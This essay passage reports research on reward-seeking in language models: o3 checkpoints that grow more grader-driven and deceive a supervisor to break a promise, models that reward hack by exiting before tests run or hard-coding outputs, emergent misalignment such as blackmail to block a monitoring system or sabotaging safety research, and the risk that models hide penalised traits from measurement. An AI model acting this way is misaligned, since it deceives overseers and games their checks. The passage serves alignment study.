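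Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected the essay because this is not true in general, and it now claims only that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A gradient step changes whichever parameters would make an action more likely, whether or not they helped produce it, so training could strengthen a computation that played little part in the original success.

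Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return, which seems to imply that a good enough agent would seize the button. Turner replies that these proofs assume the agent explores far more than any real agent could. Cocaine might be extremely rewarding to someone who has never tried it, but that doesn't force them to cross the world to get it.

Another objection is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If agents earn reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly want other things.

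### A strategy that works in many environments

The argument about red objects is strongest when there is only one environment. In another environment the goal may be blue, but the grader still decides the reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, so further reinforcement learning should make models more likely to discover and rely on it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions a similar reason, that training reinforces widely useful patterns of thought in more circumstances.

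The variety of training environments could affect which habits a model learns. Suppose training reinforces 10,000 successful attempts, and the model reasons about its grader in one of every 1,000. Training then reinforces reasoning about graders 10 times in total. If all the attempts come from one environment, training reinforces habits specific to that environment nearly 10,000 times. If every attempt comes from a different environment, it reinforces each environment's own habits only once, so reasoning about graders is reinforced more than any of them, even though it started out rare.

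The essay *Physics of RL* reports the same kind of trade-off in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a general mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

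Training in varied environments should favour any general skill, including harmless ones such as arithmetic. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only if thinking about the grader helps the model score higher or learn faster than simply working on the task. This is most likely when the skills specific to each environment are hard to learn and its grader is easy to predict.

Turner's essay allows for part of this argument, saying that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward across many of them, while reinforcing each task's own habits only narrowly. It also leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model. The rubbish robot had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model has been trained on text about graders, rewards and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward.

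### Giving a model conflicting beliefs

A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

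The researchers trained models on invented news articles, memos, style guides and similar documents. Some described OpenAI's automatic code grader as rewarding one Python style, such as single quotation marks. Others attributed the opposite preference to one other party: users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. The documents were not supposed to show an AI acting on these preferences, because a model might simply have imitated it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. GPT-5.5 did so when the prompt set the grader against the user, and it wrote the code the user wanted.

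The documents had to give two parties conflicting preferences because, in early tests where they stated only one party's preference, models assumed that the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it.

Each measurement used two copies of a model. The first copy learned that the grader wants a certain style, such as single quotation marks, and that the other party wants the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses single quotation marks in a share $p_1$ of its answers and the second in a share $p_2$, the gap is

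$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model tends towards what the grader prefers. A general preference for single quotation marks would raise both terms and cancel out. The logarithms keep the gap from shrinking towards zero when a style is already very common or very rare.

The researchers first tried the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each trained to please a known party. The gaps identified the right party in nearly every case. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that copy's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. A slight bias in the documents would produce the same result, so a change between two models is better evidence than one model's score.

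### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of parties and styles. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. Those gaps would probably have changed more if the later checkpoints had just become more responsive to the documents in general.

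The growth was clear on short Python exercises and on a task about keeping a promise, but mixed on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises. The researchers don't know why it varied between tasks.

Quotation marks are harmless, so they also tested a preference that matters. In the promise task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model can't finish its programming work without breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with the gap calculated from those rates:

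| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

When the model believed that the grader rewards finishing, its odds of breaking a promise were multiplied by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and decided to deceive the supervisor. In a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, the late model's behaviour also depended much more on the grader than the early model's did.

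The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so that belief did not make it less honest. It became more honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A developer might be encouraged that the model could behave honestly, but its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, even though the same documents said that the developer wanted something else.

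These checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Some evidence comes from models closer to release. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

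Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to its grader. For one pair of Python styles, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the style its grader favoured by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the increase. This was one attempt, made during a course, but it means the trend in o3 may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model receives, how varied that training is, or how capable the model is beforehand.

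The o3 results count against a strong reading of Turner's argument, in which reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model to act on thoughts about reward. They don't settle the narrower claim about "reward optimizers", agents that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A model could follow its grader because it wants reward for its own sake, because it treats the grader as the best guide to the task, or because high scores protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish between these motives. Redwood Research suggests that a model seeking reward only to serve a long-term aim would need an extra step of reasoning that training never uses, so the model might gradually lose that step.

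### How unrewarded traits spread

Reward-seeking is one of many traits that can spread even when nobody meant to reward them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens using an equation George Price published in 1970 for natural selection.

Let $s_t(x,a)$ measure how much of a trait answer $a$ to prompt $x$ shows at training step $t$. It might be 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let $T_t$ be the average of this score over the answers the model gives, and let $\omega_t$ be an answer's probability after the next update divided by its probability before. Then

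$$\Delta T_t = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t].$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability. The last term accounts for changes in the score of a given answer. It is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, since a flattering answer stays flattering however the model changes.

Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, and two of them flatter the user. An update multiplies the probability of one flattering answer by 1.4 because it is correct, multiplies the probability of a plain answer by 0.6 because it is incorrect, and leaves the other two unchanged. The covariance between flattery and the multiplier is 0.1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Rewarding correctness was enough to cause this rise, because the correct answer that became more likely was also flattering.

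The toy example in the study works the same way on a larger scale. It has 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer has a hidden quality, which is the only thing that affects its chance of earning reward. Some answers also have a trait that can be more common among good answers, more common among bad ones, or unrelated to quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when it was associated with good answers and less common when it was associated with bad ones, and the equation reproduced both curves. Animal breeding can have similar side effects. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they had floppy ears and spotted coats.

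The equation follows from the definitions, so no experiment could contradict it. Soubki and colleagues instead tested whether a sample of a language model's answers is enough to estimate the equation's terms. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

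When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, it learned to ignore them. The questions had four options, so a random guess would also be right 25 per cent of the time. The final estimates from the equation were within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion.

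Unlike the foxes' ears, the trait in this experiment was itself useful, because copying a good suggestion helped the model earn reward. But copying was a poor substitute for arithmetic. The suggestions were right half the time, so a model that always copied them would get half its answers wrong. The model seems to have gotten stuck on copying because it was easy to find and better than guessing, much like the mediocre answers that Shang and colleagues studied.

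The equation also worked for internal traits. The researchers followed 15 features of the internal activity of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it trained on primary-school mathematics problems. The equation's estimates of how these features would change had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, to keep the scores comparable. In ordinary training, a model's internal representation of a trait can shift, which makes the equation's last term hard to interpret.

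Calculating $\omega_t$ requires the updated model, so the equation can account only for changes that have already happened. A developer could still use it during a long training run to check which traits each stretch of training had favoured.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

The traits that go with a rewarded act can depend on the circumstances. For example, someone who picks a lock may be a burglar or a locksmith whom the owner has called. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread of misbehaviour from narrow training "emergent misalignment".

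In inoculation prompting, the developer tries to stop the spread by adding an instruction during training that permits the shortcut. The model still learns the shortcut, but as something it is allowed to do. The developer removes the instruction after training.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and the prompt hinted at both tricks. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly all the time.

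The researchers then measured misbehaviour elsewhere. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to prevent a new monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor looked for other problems, such as deceiving users. Models that had learned to cheat without the added instruction permitting it misbehaved more than models that never learned to cheat, while those that had learned with the instruction misbehaved about as much as models that never learned.

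The method doesn't stop the model from cheating, and it can make cheating spread faster during training. Its benefits may depend on the model and the wording. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

### The same message in documents

A developer can't add an instruction during later training if someone else carries out that training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to give the model the same message in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They trained the model on these documents and then gave it the same programming training without the added instruction.

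The documents seemed to work at first. The model described reward hacking more favourably than before, defended this view in debates, and approved more of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score from ten measures, where higher is worse, the four cheating runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five without documents or permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

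Some of the harm came before any programming training, because the documents alone made the model more likely to act against the monitoring system. But the two groups still differed without that scenario. The document-trained models learned to cheat sooner, but they did not practise it for much longer, because learning almost stops once every attempt in a group earns the same reward.

The researchers think the documents failed because they had to override an association the model already had, presumably from original training text that often linked cheating with bad character. To test whether documents could create a new association, they wrote others that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences. A model trained on these and then taught to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Teaching a model to cheat without these documents had no such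 effect.

The cheese experiment in the previous section also created a new association, but creating an association is a different task from preventing one, and these experiments differ in more than the strength of the old link. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of problems, and developers who train on far more text might get a better result. Even so, their model's stated views were a poor guide to how later training would change it. Baines and colleagues' dispatcher was misleading in the same way, because it still endorsed a charter it had stopped following.

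The permission in the prompt may have worked because it was present each time the model cheated. The model had an innocent reason for cheating in front of it when the cheating was reinforced, whereas it had to recall and apply the reason in the documents by itself.

### What this means for choosing an indirect reward

Turner's account explains why an indirect reward can be safe to use temporarily when the agent knows nothing about graders. A novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge teaches the agent to fetch keys and open doors. If those habits also earn points, the score can keep reinforcing them after the bonus is removed. For the designer, whether a reward builds useful habits matters more than whether it would be safe to maximize without limit.

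An indirect reward may also teach a language model what its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model might adapt quickly when the designer switches to a better objective, which would make training look successful. But its good behaviour would depend on its prediction of what the current grader will reward, and that prediction could not guide it where nobody is grading.

The usual way to stop an agent from pursuing a correlate is to vary its training. If the cheese is sometimes away from the dish, a mouse that goes to the dish loses reward. This doesn't work against reward-seeking, because the grader determines the reward in every environment. Variety could even encourage reward-seeking if the prediction of van der Weij and colleagues is right. Designers still need variety to rule out narrower mistakes, so they also need tests that separate what the grader rewards from what the designers want,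 like those on the o3 checkpoints.

A designer who knows that a reward sometimes reinforces a shortcut can fix the reward or, if that isn't possible, say in the training prompt that the shortcut is allowed. This permission influences the model's reasons for acting, which reward alone doesn't determine. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the gap between reward and motivation as both a risk and an opportunity for developers.

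Soubki and colleagues suggest another option, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. A reward-seeking model could then learn to hide the trait from whatever measures it, so the designer would need a test kept out of training, like Anthropic's honeypots.
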